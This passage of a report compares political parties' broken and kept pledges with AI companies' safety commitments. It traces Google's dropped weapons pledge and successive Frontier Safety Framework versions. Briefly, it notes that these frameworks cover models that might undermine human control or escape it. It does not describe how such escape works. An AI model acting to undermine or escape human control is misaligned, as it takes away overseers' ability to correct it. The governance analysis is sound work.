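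The Greens were under strong pressure from NATO allies as well as the SPD. Fischer learned of American plans for Yugoslavia on a trip to Washington before he took office, and the coalition would hardly have survived a Green refusal. But some leading Greens had changed their minds earlier. Jachnow, a harsh critic of the party, writes that Fischer's ally Daniel Cohn-Bendit had been preparing the ground for military intervention since the Yugoslav wars began. Fischer had argued for protecting civilians by force after the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995. Entering government did not change these politicians' minds, but it probably determined how quickly the rest of the party had to follow them.

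### The nuclear exit of 2000

In the early 1980s the Greens demanded an immediate halt to all nuclear power in Germany. The SPD, their future coalition partner, partly agreed and resolved in 1986 to abandon nuclear power within ten years, as the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, notes. In October 1998 the two parties agreed to legislate to end nuclear power. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to negotiate the terms with the power companies, partly to avoid compensation claims, and the talks lasted until June 2000.

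By then the Greens were asking for a maximum running life of 30 years per reactor, and they got 32. The agreement converted these years into an amount of electricity that each reactor could still produce, and companies could transfer unused amounts between reactors. The newest reactor had entered service in 1989, which implied that the last one would close in about 2021, but the agreement set no date. Only two reactors closed while the Greens were in office, in 2003 and 2005, and 17 were still running when they left.

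A party congress in Münster approved the deal nine days after the government and the companies had reached it. Poguntke called the outcome "hardly a convincing victory". He thought the Greens had little leverage, because Schröder could have replaced them with the FDP or even the Christian Democrats, while the Greens' only alternative was opposition. The Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, soon faced blockades of nuclear waste transports by people who had once been among the party's most loyal supporters.

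In this report's terms, the deal revised the founding demand and was a partial success. The Greens gave up their timetable but won the principle of a phase-out, and German law limited for the first time how long reactors could run. Coalition pressure came from the chancellor. The power companies exerted something close to funding pressure, since they owned the reactors and could have sued for compensation. Poguntke noticed that Green ministers in five countries achieved most where reform cost businesses little, for example on the legal status of gay couples and the rights of immigrants.

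Voters' reactions are harder to interpret. After joining the government, the party lost heavily at every state election up to the time Poguntke was writing, and he concluded that voters had punished it for governing. But in September 2002 it won 8.6%, its best national result up to that point. Any anger the compromises caused had either faded or mattered less to voters than other issues.

### Back in government, 2021 to 2025

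The Greens returned to office in December 2021 with 14.7% of the vote, more than twice their share in 1998. Habeck became minister for the economy and climate, and Annalena Baerbock became foreign minister. Russia invaded Ukraine less than three months later, and each decision below followed from the invasion or the energy shortage it caused.

Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022. The FDP wanted to run them into 2024, and public opinion was moving in the same direction. This was an ordinary policy question for most German parties, but the Bertelsmann Foundation's *The Nuclear Option* calls it "existential" for the Greens. Habeck proposed holding two of the reactors in reserve until April 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz then used his authority over the cabinet to order that all three could run until 15 April at the latest, and they closed that day. Coalition pressure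 thus produced a small revision, a delay of three and a half months in an exit the Greens had sought for more than 40 years.

The coal agreement was a bigger trade. In October 2022 Habeck and the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia reached a deal with the energy company RWE to stop burning lignite in the Rhineland in 2030, eight years before the legal deadline. Five villages in the mine's path would survive. In return the ministers accepted that RWE would dig up the nearly empty hamlet of Lützerath, and that two generating units due to close in 2022 would run until March 2024. A Green party congress narrowly rejected a motion to stop the demolition. In January 2023 police removed the climate activists who had occupied the site, many of whom had expected the Greens to support them.

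RWE was in the stronger bargaining position because it owned the land, the courts had ruled in its favour and the country was short of energy. RWE's leverage was the closest the Greens came to funding pressure. The coalition's programme had promised an exit from coal "ideally" by 2030 and had left Lützerath to the courts, so the demolition did not breach the programme. The outcome was a partial success. The eastern German coalfields kept their deadline of 2038, and the deal achieved less in the Rhineland if, as its critics argued, rising carbon prices would have closed the plants there by about 2030 anyway.

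The Greens' shift on arming Ukraine fits the theories least well. In its 2021 manifesto, the party called for an end to weapons exports to war zones. That spring, Habeck suggested giving Ukraine defensive weapons, and others in the party contradicted him. Within days of Russia's 2022 invasion, the government sent anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, and the Greens soon pressed a hesitant Scholz to send heavier weapons.

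This breached the manifesto's wording. But coalition pressure cannot explain it, because the Greens were ahead of their main partner on this issue, and neither funding nor administrative pressure seems to have mattered much. The change also looks more like learning than most of the others in this section. The old rule was meant to keep German weapons from fuelling wars and repression, but following it after the invasion would have helped the aggressor. A careful drafter might have included an exception for countries under attack.

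The coalition broke up in November 2024 when Scholz dismissed his FDP finance minister. At the election in February 2025 the Greens fell to 11.6% and went into opposition. Henriques (2024), in *Europe on the Ballot*, had already found that every Green party that joined a government during the "green wave" around 2019 went on to lose support. In the German election the Greens lost three percentage points, while the SPD lost about nine and the FDP about seven. Being in an unpopular government would be enough to explain the Greens' loss, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters minded the compromises.

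### The case for compromise

Many German Greens would disagree that this was a decline, and would say that governing is how a party gets its policies enacted. Energy Transition's *The German Greens* (2017) contrasts the party's pragmatism with Greens elsewhere who prefer to stay "clean in the opposition". The first coalition passed the Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, which guaranteed producers a price for wind and solar power, and the second completed the nuclear exit. The Greens also made smaller gains by enforcing existing laws, which Poguntke considered an underrated source of their influence.

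Some of the party's influence came while it was in opposition. In 2010 a coalition of Christian Democrats and the FDP extended the reactors' lives under pressure from the energy industry. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed course, immediately closed eight reactors and set 2022 as the end date for the rest. This gave the Greens the fixed date they had failed to get in government.

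Kayser and Rehmert (2020), in *Coalition Prospects and Policy Change*, argue that Merkel abandoned nuclear power partly to prepare for a future coalition with the Greens. The FDP had collapsed in the polls while the Greens were rising, and her party's estimated chance of returning to government without the Greens had dropped by about ten percentage points. Abandoning nuclear power removed the main obstacle to an alliance. Fukushima had also changed public opinion, so her motives cannot be determined from this one episode.

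To test the idea more widely, they studied nine European countries between 1990 and 2012. They combined monthly polls with a statistical model of past coalition formation to estimate how likely each Green party was to enter government if an election were held at a given time. They compared these probabilities with an OECD index of how strict each country's environmental policy was, which mainly covered air and climate policy.

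When a Green party's chance of joining a government rose, policy tended to become stricter. A rise of ten percentage points was associated with an increase of 0.07 to 0.27 points, depending on the model, on an index that ranged from about 0.6 to 4.1 in the sample. The Greens' standing in the polls had no detectable effect by itself. Their chance of joining also made no difference when the prime minister's party could easily form a government without them. The pattern held whether or not the Greens were in government at the time.

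Kayser and Rehmert do not claim to have proved that coalition prospects cause stricter policy, since other things may have changed at the same time. In their main models, having Greens in government went with somewhat looser environmental policy than the party's coalition chances alone would predict, which is awkward for defenders of compromise. Larger parties may have less reason to court a partner that has already joined them, but the study did not test that explanation.

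The study supports part of the Greens' reply, because it suggests that a party can change policy by being an acceptable coalition partner. A party that refused every compromise would have had no coalition prospects and, on this evidence, less influence. But the study measures what governments did about the environment, not whether a party kept its word, and the Kosovo decision brought no environmental gain to offset the breach.

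### How the five expectations fare

The first expectation, that parties give up promises when they share power, has the most support. The Greens softened their position on combat missions in the coalition agreement, before the war began, and gave up their nuclear timetable to a chancellor who had other possible partners. A party can also drop a promise because it has changed its mind, as with the arms deliveries.

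The Greens' record gives some support to the second claim, that promises costly to financiers are dropped first. The power companies got time, RWE got coal, and the Greens won most easily on matters that cost business little. But these companies did not finance the party, so they are only loosely comparable to an AI developer's investors.

Consistent with the third expectation, leaders did shed rules that bound them, but slowly and incompletely. Winning a partial exemption for the executive took them from 1998 to 2003, and they succeeded only after moving the decision from a congress that required a two-thirds majority to a ballot that required half. Who can change a company's safety rules, and by what majority, would also matter a good deal.

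The Greens also came to organise themselves more like established parties, which fits the fourth expectation. On nuclear power, however, the Christian Democrats moved towards the Greens.

The fifth expectation, that promises to refrain last longer than promises to act, fits the Greens' record poorly. Refraining was easy for them only until others asked them to act. They abandoned their opposition to combat missions within months of taking office, and their opposition to arming countries at war within days of the invasion of Ukraine. Their promise to close the reactors required laws, negotiations and two spells in government, but it was fulfilled in 2023.

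## Syriza and the Five Star Movement in office

The German Greens owed no money to the power companies that resisted them, so we can learn little from their record about governments whose creditors object to their promises. Greece's government faced such creditors in 2015, which made its promises much harder to keep. Syriza, an alliance of left-wing groups formed in 2004, won less than 5% of the vote in 2009 and more than 36% in January 2015. It had promised to end the spending cuts that Greece's lenders required. By August it had accepted further cuts in return for a new loan.

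Italy's Five Star Movement also rose during the euro crisis, but Italy avoided a bailout, and no creditor had as much power over the party as Greece's creditors had over Syriza. Five Star had promised to do politics differently, under rules that its founders wrote and could rewrite. Comparing the two parties helps separate the effects of dependence on lenders from those of leaders' control over their own rules, but only partly, because Syriza's leaders also rewrote rules.

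### The Thessaloniki programme

Successive Greek governments had agreed to spending cuts and other reforms in return for loans from European lenders and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Greeks called these agreements memoranda. In September 2014 Syriza published *The Thessaloniki Programme*, which set out what it would do instead.

Syriza wanted creditors to write off most of Greece's public debt, as Germany's creditors had done in 1953, but it could only promise to fight for that. It did commit to replacing the memorandum with a "National Reconstruction Plan" in its first days in government, "before and regardless of the negotiation outcome".

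Syriza put the plan's cost at €11.4 billion. This included €2 billion for abolishing a property tax, €543 million for a Christmas bonus to 1.26 million pensioners on low pensions, and €350 million for medical care for the uninsured unemployed. The plan would also restore the minimum wage to €751 and bring back collective wage agreements, which Syriza expected to cost the state nothing. Syriza planned to pay for the programme with €12 billion, a quarter of it from European funds and another quarter from money set aside for Greek banks. The plan was supposed to go ahead whatever the lenders decided, yet it relied partly on European money. Party leader Alexis Tsipras nevertheless wrote before the election that the programme was not open to negotiation (*Excerpts from Alexis Tsipras article in Sunday Avgi newspaper*).

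### From the election to the third loan

Syriza fell just short of a majority in January 2015 and formed a coalition with the Independent Greeks, a small right-wing party that shared Syriza's main aim of opposing the memoranda. Coalition pressure therefore cannot explain much of what followed.

Banks borrow from the central bank against collateral, usually bonds. Greek government bonds were rated too low to qualify, but the European Central Bank (ECB) had waived the rating requirement. On 4 February it withdrew the waiver, explaining in *Eligibility of Greek bonds used as collateral in Eurosystem monetary policy operations* (2015) that it could no longer assume Greece would successfully complete the review of its existing loan programme. Greek banks without other collateral now had to rely on emergency loans from the Bank of Greece, and the ECB controlled how much the Bank of Greece could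 lend. These loans carried interest of 1.55% instead of 0.05%, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Greece*, a case study of the crisis.

The Syriza government reached an interim agreement with its lenders on 20 February 2015. The lenders later complained that it had passed laws that went back on earlier commitments. Between December 2014 and 28 June 2015, depositors withdrew €47.6 billion from the banks, or 27.5% of all deposits. Emergency lending to the banks rose to €87 billion.

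In late June, Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' terms. On 27 June the eurozone's finance ministers refused to extend the existing programme, and the next day the ECB capped emergency lending at its current level (*ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015). Fortune (2015) reported that Tsipras said on television that this had forced the Greek central bank to recommend closing the banks. The banks closed, and people could withdraw only €60 a day from cash machines. On 30 June Greece missed a payment to the IMF.

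More than 60% of voters rejected the terms on 5 July, as Tsipras had urged. The ECB kept the cap in place the following day (*ELA to Greek banks maintained*, 2015). A week after the referendum, the eurozone's leaders listed what Greece had to do before talks on a new loan could begin. Their statement (Euro Summit, 2015) contradicted the Thessaloniki programme on nearly every major point.

| Subject | Syriza's programme, September 2014 | Eurozone leaders' terms, July 2015 |
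|---|---|---|
| Public debt | Write off most of its nominal value | No cut in nominal value, but possibly more time to pay |
| Public property | Transfer some to social security funds instead of selling it | Place assets in a fund meant to raise €50 billion through sales and other means |
| Labour law | Restore collective agreements and stop mass layoffs | Review both with the lenders, with no return to past policies that they considered harmful to growth |
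| Pensions | Restore them gradually, starting with the Christmas bonus | "Ambitious" reforms, with the first measures due within three days |
| New laws | Replace the memorandum whatever the lenders say | Agree draft laws in relevant areas with the lenders before parliament sees them |

The government won a few concessions. The leaders exempted its law on the humanitarian crisis from a review of the legislation they objected to. Sven Giegold's *Compromise with the Greek government comparison Euro Summit statement and Eurogroup draft* (2015) shows that the leaders also dropped a proposal for Greece to leave the euro temporarily, which had been in a draft that afternoon.

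The banks reopened on 20 July, and on 19 August the European Commission signed a third programme worth up to €86 billion. Syriza split over the programme. Of its 149 members of parliament, 38 had voted against the new memorandum (Vittori, 2018, *Party change in 'populist' parties in government*), and many of them formed a new party, Popular Unity. Tsipras called an election for September and won it with 35.5%, almost the same share as in January, while Popular Unity failed to reach the 3% needed to enter parliament.

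Voters could choose a party that stood by the original promise, and very few did. That looks like consent after the fact, like the consent the Greens' members gave to the Kosovo war. But turnout was the lowest since Greece's return to democracy in 1974, and the government had already signed the loan.

### Lost means or changed aims?

Syriza broke its central commitment when it signed a new memorandum after promising to replace the existing one. The events of 2015 suggest that it had lost the means to keep its promise. The government held out for five months, asked voters to reject the lenders' terms, and gave in only when the banks were shut.

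Syriza's remaining option was probably to take Greece out of the euro. In remarks published in the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Left has the duty to help the country exit the crisis*, Tsipras argued that this would mean "even more plundering" of the country and that poorer people would lose their bank deposits. Most Greeks did not want to leave either. The lenders' own evaluation, the European Stability Mechanism's *Lessons from Financial Assistance to Greece* (2020), concluded that the loans had prevented a forced exit.

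Syriza had therefore promised both to end austerity and to stay in the euro. These promises turned out to be incompatible, and the party had not told voters which one it would drop. Some of its leaders had foreseen the problem. A senior party figure recalled that Panagiotis Lafazanis, who led the party's left, told Tsipras before the election that he could not carry out a left-wing programme inside the European Union, and that Tsipras replied that he could.

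This recollection comes from Brown's *The Decline of Greece's Syriza* (2025), which draws on 20 interviews in 2022 and 2024 with current and former Syriza members and activists from other left-wing groups. Brown very much doubts that more experienced negotiators could have got better terms. He also argues that Tsipras and his allies went further than the lenders required, particularly after the loan programme ended in 2018 and after the party lost office in 2019. They could have returned to more left-wing policies, but instead they courted centrists and former supporters of PASOK, the centre-left party that Syriza had displaced.

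Syriza did not move back towards its old positions once the lenders had less control over it, which suggests that the lenders were not the only cause. This was partly because many of the people who would have pressed for a return had left. Brown estimates that 60% to 70% of the youth wing left in 2015, and a founding member told him that those who split off that year made up about a quarter of the party's experienced organisers. Thomeczek writes that Syriza's parliamentary group also became more moderate after September 2015 because its radicals were no longer in it, so those who stayed need not have changed their minds. The party seems to have lost the means to pursue its aims before it changed them, and that loss contributed to the change by driving out the people most attached to the old aims.

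The government still delivered some of what it had promised. It gave two million uninsured people free health care and introduced free school meals and a minimum income for the poor. It also extended citizenship to second-generation immigrants and recognised civil partnerships for same-sex couples. But it cut pensions, raised income tax on the middle class and privatised airports. The promises it kept tended to be ones that were cheap or did not bother creditors, much as Poguntke found with Green ministers.

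The European Stability Mechanism's evaluation found signs that Greece's lenders timed their payments more by the country's need for cash than by its progress on reforms. The evaluators suspected that fear of a default had influenced the lenders but lacked the detailed data to confirm it. A borrower whose collapse would hurt its lenders may have some leverage over how strictly they enforce their terms, even if, like Greece, it has little say in setting them.

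### Power at the top of Syriza

Tsipras also gained power inside the party. At Syriza's founding congress as a single party in 2013, he won a majority, while the left-wing factions kept seats on the central committee. At the next congress, in 2016, he was the only candidate for leader and won 93.5% of the vote. He shrank the central committee and secured up to a quarter of its seats for government officials. Many of the other seats went to members of parliament, so the body meant to supervise the government overlapped heavily with it.

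Administrative pressure contributed, because the state needed staff and Syriza sent it many of its most capable people, which depleted the party outside government. One of Brown's interviewees said that the president hand-picked many election candidates, although the congress and ordinary members officially had a say.

In 2022 Syriza let all members elect the president and the central committee directly, instead of through delegates to a congress. Tsipras called this more democratic. The party's left opposed it because local branches and the congress would lose their role in debating and choosing leaders. Between 2019 and 2022 the party had admitted 100,000 to 120,000 new members, who paid €2 to join and were generally more moderate than existing members. Brown concludes that the change helped Tsipras bypass his critics. The German Greens' leaders had also bypassed a hostile congress by holding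 a ballot of all members.

The new system protected Tsipras's circle only briefly. Tsipras resigned after Syriza's vote fell to 18% in June 2023. Members then chose Stefanos Kasselakis, a businessman with no history in the party or the Greek left, over several established figures. The party removed him eleven months later.

Brown held some of his interviews after Syriza's collapse in 2023, and several interviewees had left the party, but the interviewees, including members who stayed loyal, broadly agreed that its leaders had moderated it and sidelined their critics. He attributes the drift to the lack of a trade union or protest movement strong enough to hold the leaders to their promises. This seems plausible, though one party's history cannot establish it. His further claim, that giving up its radical programme ruined Syriza, is harder to accept, because the parties that broke away to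 keep that programme did worse. Popular Unity failed to enter parliament in 2015, and again in 2023 in an alliance with the party of Syriza's former finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis.

### The Five Star Movement's rules

The comedian Beppe Grillo and Gianroberto Casaleggio, who ran an internet company, founded the Five Star Movement in October 2009. They promised direct democracy, in which members rather than politicians would decide, but their first statute contained no procedure for it. The founders owned the trademark on the party's logo, and Casaleggio's company supplied the party's staff and certified its local candidate lists. The movement expelled several prominent local figures, and others left, amid complaints that it was undemocratic.

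The Five Star Movement's clearest restraint was its refusal to make deals with other parties. It held to this after winning 25.6% of the vote in 2013, so the centre-left and centre-right had to govern together. In 2018 it won 32.7% and, after long bargaining, formed a government with the League, a radical-right party, under a signed "governing contract". Within five years it had also governed with the centre-left Democratic Party, its old enemy, and joined Mario Draghi's technocratic cabinet.

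It is debatable whether the 2018 coalition broke the Five Star Movement's promise, since the movement had refused alliances after a different election. But it had certainly given up the principle. The movement lost little by refusing alliances in 2013, when it could present itself as the only real opposition. By 2018 it was the largest party but had no majority, so refusing again would have meant giving up the chance to lead a government. This is another case against the expectation that promises not to do something last longer, because the movement's success gave it more to lose by keeping its promise.

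The movement's leaders had begun changing its internal rules well before they entered government. After the 2013 election, Casaleggio was ill and Grillo could not supervise the party alone, so they set up a small committee to coordinate it. The statute did not provide for this committee, which was soon dissolved. They revised the statute in 2015 and 2016, and at the end of 2017 Luigi Di Maio presented a more thorough revision drafted by the leadership. He argued that the party was ready to govern and that its candidate for prime minister should also be its political leader. The new head of the party got extensive powers, including control over its members of parliament under rules adopted in 2018.

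The 2017 statute limited the new post of party leader to two consecutive terms. It also made the party's founder, Grillo, its "guarantor", a counterweight to the leader, and set no limit on how long Grillo could serve in that role.

Members voted online on many of these matters, and the movement could change its statute without holding a congress. Members also voted issue by issue, over almost eight months, on its 2018 election programme, which ran to about 350 pages. In letting members vote on the programme this way, the movement came closer to its promise of direct democracy than it had in its early years. But the voting platform, Rousseau, belonged to a separate association founded by Davide Casaleggio (Gianroberto's son) and two of the movement's politicians. When members voted on a new statute, the leaders had written it, and the party did not control the organisation that ran the vote.

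The movement's refusal of public money and its two-term limit for elected members were also central to its image. Vittori's study, published in October 2018, only months into the first coalition, does not trace either rule. It provides good evidence of how the leaders prepared for power, but only weak evidence of how five years in office affected the movement's rules.

### Dependence and self-written rules

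Vittori found that unexpected success prompted both Syriza and the Five Star Movement to reorganise, whereas researchers usually expect parties to reform after a bad defeat. He also found that both centralised power partly in anticipation of governing. Syriza needed two congresses and split along the way, while the Five Star leaders needed only online consultations. In both parties, whichever group was strongest at the time steered the changes.

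This supports Michels more than the record of kept pledges did. Syriza gave up its economic promises because it depended on lenders, but no lender asked it to weaken its congress. The Five Star Movement strengthened its leaders without pressure from any creditor. Organisations may abandon promises about what they will do because they depend on others, while success may be enough to weaken promises about who controls them. Two parties can only suggest such a pattern, but it would explain why market power might protect a company's commitments about what it will do and endanger those about who controls it.

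Both parties lost votes as a result of governing. In *Anti-Austerity Parties Ten Years Later*, Padoan (2025) compared new or newly successful parties in five countries and found that joining a government hurt every party that did so. France's La France Insoumise, which never governed, held up better. The Five Star Movement recovered to about 15% in 2022 by presenting itself as an outsider again, helped by the Democratic Party's refusal to work with it, but fell below 10% in the 2024 European election. Padoan's comparison covers too few parties to separate anger over broken promises from the ordinary unpopularity of governments.

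The Greek case shows that an organisation's sole funder may have to demand very little of it. At the decisive moment, the ECB only declined to lend more while depositors were withdrawing their money. A computing provider or investor could put similar pressure on an AI developer by not extending credit as its costs rose, and no contract would record a demand to weaken its safety rules. Anyone judging such a developer's promises should therefore ask how long it could operate if its main supplier stopped, and which promise it would drop first. Syriza held out for about five months and had not told voters which promise it would drop first. Most companies are less exposed than Greece was because they can look for another investor, while a country cannot change its central bank without changing its currency.

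When an organization writes its own rules, it matters most who can change them and who runs the vote. The Greens' two-thirds requirement held their leaders back for years, while the Five Star leaders could draft a new statute and put it to members online. The same factors matter for Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit board, which are meant to restrain those companies' executives. Both parties also began rewriting their rules before they took office, so a company's rules are worth watching while its leaders are preparing for a large investment or stock market listing.

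## Google and DeepMind: promises after an acquisition

Syriza and the Five Star Movement gained power quickly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did later, so it is hard to tell whether gaining power or having it changed them. Google already dominated web search in most countries when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, and it had revenue of $66 billion that year. Its promises should have weakened early if market power weakens promises, but mainly after November 2022 if competition does. That month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's search business faced its first serious threat in years.

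### What DeepMind asked for in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, reportedly sold it to Google on the condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology and that nobody use the technology for military purposes. Google has never published the contract, so the terms are known only from press reports and the founders' later remarks. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a separate agreement gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) DeepMind might build.

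Google never named the board's members. The journalist Parmy Olson later wrote that it met once, in 2015, and then faded away. In this report's terms, that is a lapse. It was hard to see from outside because Google never announced that the board had ended.

The founders then sought legal protection for their independence. For several years they negotiated with Google over a new structure for DeepMind, and one option resembled a nonprofit. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks the month before. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, was its owner, its lender and almost its only customer. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed it.

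DeepMind had already lost a smaller oversight body, a panel of independent reviewers it appointed in 2016 to scrutinise its work with British hospitals. The panel closed after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

The military condition is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether Google breached it without seeing the contract that contains it. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit builds the Gemini models, which Google sells to governments and businesses. A rule about DeepMind's technology is much weaker when that technology is also Google's main AI product. In August 2024 Time reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts.

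### The weapons pledge

Google made its best-known AI promise under pressure from its own staff. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in spring 2018, and some resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

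The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another was technology that gathers or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The other two were technologies likely to cause overall harm and technologies that contravene international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

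The weapons clause was specific enough to count as a commitment, although "principal purpose" left room for argument about software with many uses. The surveillance clause was weaker, since governments disagree about which norms are accepted. The pledge seems to have limited Google's business at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. By December 2022 it had won a share of the contract's successor. This was compatible with the pledge, since cloud computing is not a weapon, but it gave Google a growing business with a customer that buys weapons.

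On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Hassabis, who had helped negotiate the military condition in 2014, explained the change in a post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They described a global competition for AI leadership in a more complex geopolitical landscape and argued that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used.

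In its new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but it no longer rules out any category of product, which makes them weaker than the old ones. Google published a reason for the change but no evidence that the old rule had failed, for example by blocking plainly harmless work. The argument for the change is that democracies need capable armed forces and that a company which refuses to help leaves the work to others. Even if one accepts that argument, the change can still be called erosion, because the people who wrote the pledge in 2018 already knew that other companies would take the contracts.

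The employees who had won the pledge were also in a weaker position by then. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-in protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Brown argues that Syriza drifted because it lacked a strong movement to restrain its leaders, and the same may be true of Google. The evidence is thin, though, because nobody knows how executives weighed the risk of another employee revolt.

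### Four versions of a safety policy

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and days before an international AI summit in Seoul. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping an amateur develop a known biological weapon. Google runs "early warning" tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. It then applies security measures against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse by customers.

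Under the first version, if a model triggered a warning before the protections were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. Google could therefore have kept the promise without pausing anything. A critic complained in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post from the week of publication, that Google's document "doesn't contain commitments". That slightly overstates the problem, but the original commitment to pause was weaker than later accounts imply.

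Google DeepMind released the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on the same day that Google dropped the weapons pledge. Tom Lue, DeepMind's general counsel, told Semafor that a company at the forefront of capabilities also had to be at the forefront of safety (*Google releases new AI safety framework*). The third version (Google DeepMind, 2025) followed in September 2025, and the fourth (Google DeepMind, 2026) in April 2026. The fourth was still the newest in late September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous*.

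| Provision | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | "would put on hold" work, "or implement additional protocols" | Plan "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold | No mention of a hold |
| Rivals' conduct | Not mentioned | Adoption "may depend on" what others do | Rivals' weak safeguards can count in favour of a release | As in 3.0 |
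| Speeding up AI research | For example, algorithms improve 3 times as fast | For example, progress at 2 times 2020–2024 rates | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
| Who reviews decisions | No body named | Three councils named as examples | "appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0 |

The hold became optional and then disappeared. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, a model that has reached a critical level can still go to outside users only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Further development is less restricted. It depends only on security against theft, which Google may judge adequate because it matches what rivals apply to similar models.

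Google also changed how its framework treats rivals. Version 2.0 said that Google's adoption of the whole framework "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar rules. Version 3.0 removed those words but added a narrower clause about releases, in which Google argues that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". This may well be true of any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

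*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised their policies during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. Five of Google's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 lowered its scores. Three of them appear in the table: the reasoning about rivals, the vaguer thresholds and the loss of the named councils. The other two concern what happens after release. In version 2.0, Google listed the information it would use to monitor a model and said the safety case "will be updated". In version 3.0, it mentions only "post-market monitoring" and says safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

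Stelling and colleagues warn that some of these changes may reflect learning, and that a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice. They say outsiders cannot tell which happened without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. Google had given some reasons in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which presented the new thresholds as a refinement that would direct the strictest measures at the most serious threats. That could justify changing a threshold, but it does not explain why the new one has no number. Without one, a company could double the pace of its research and still claim that progress was not "substantially accelerating".

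A California law passed in 2025 may also have encouraged vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that it lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks. This gives those developers a reason to avoid making precise promises.

Version 2.0 also extended the biological threshold to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, recommended a security level for each misuse threshold, and covered models that might deliberately undermine human control. Version 3.0 added large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs to the risks covered, and required a safety case before Google made wide internal use of models capable of speeding up AI research.

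Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and called for stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It turned the rules on models that might escape control, which version 3.0 had labelled "illustrative only", into a promise of regular risk assessments. Its change log lists the additions but leaves out at least one small loosening. Google had promised that the framework "will be updated" at least once a year, and now promises only that it "will be reviewed".

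*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on a blog by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, judged the new version an improvement overall but criticised its new governance section for leaving out who can block a release and what happens when teams disagree. Google therefore has a wider range of safeguards than before, but its promises about when to stop and who decides have become vaguer.

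Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on a Russian technology site, that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks were to move from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations in September 2026. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, but it could also put them under managers whose job is to defend the company.

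### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023 Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for significant new public models. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one. About three weeks later it published a short "model card", the usual summary of a model's abilities and tests, but outside experts complained that the card had too little detail to show whether the model was safe. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available.

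Google published the fuller report in June. In it, the company disclosed that the model had set off the early warning for help with cyberattacks, but concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. The reports were meant to make such findings public at release. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google answered that it was meeting them, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

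Google's defence fits the wording of its policy better than the purpose of its promise. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only for "general availability", meaning public release without significant restrictions on users or uses, so an experimental release was arguably exempt. But members of the public were already using the model, and if a company can postpone a report by calling a release experimental, the promise has no real deadline. Google probably did fall short of its commitment for several weeks, though the commitment was loosely worded.

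Version 3.0 closed part of this gap six months later by requiring a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first release to anyone outside Google. Version 3.1 lets Google skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, which seems reasonable. Neither version commits Google to publishing the results by a given date, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page now links to safety reports, including one for Gemini 3 Pro.

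### Before and after ChatGPT

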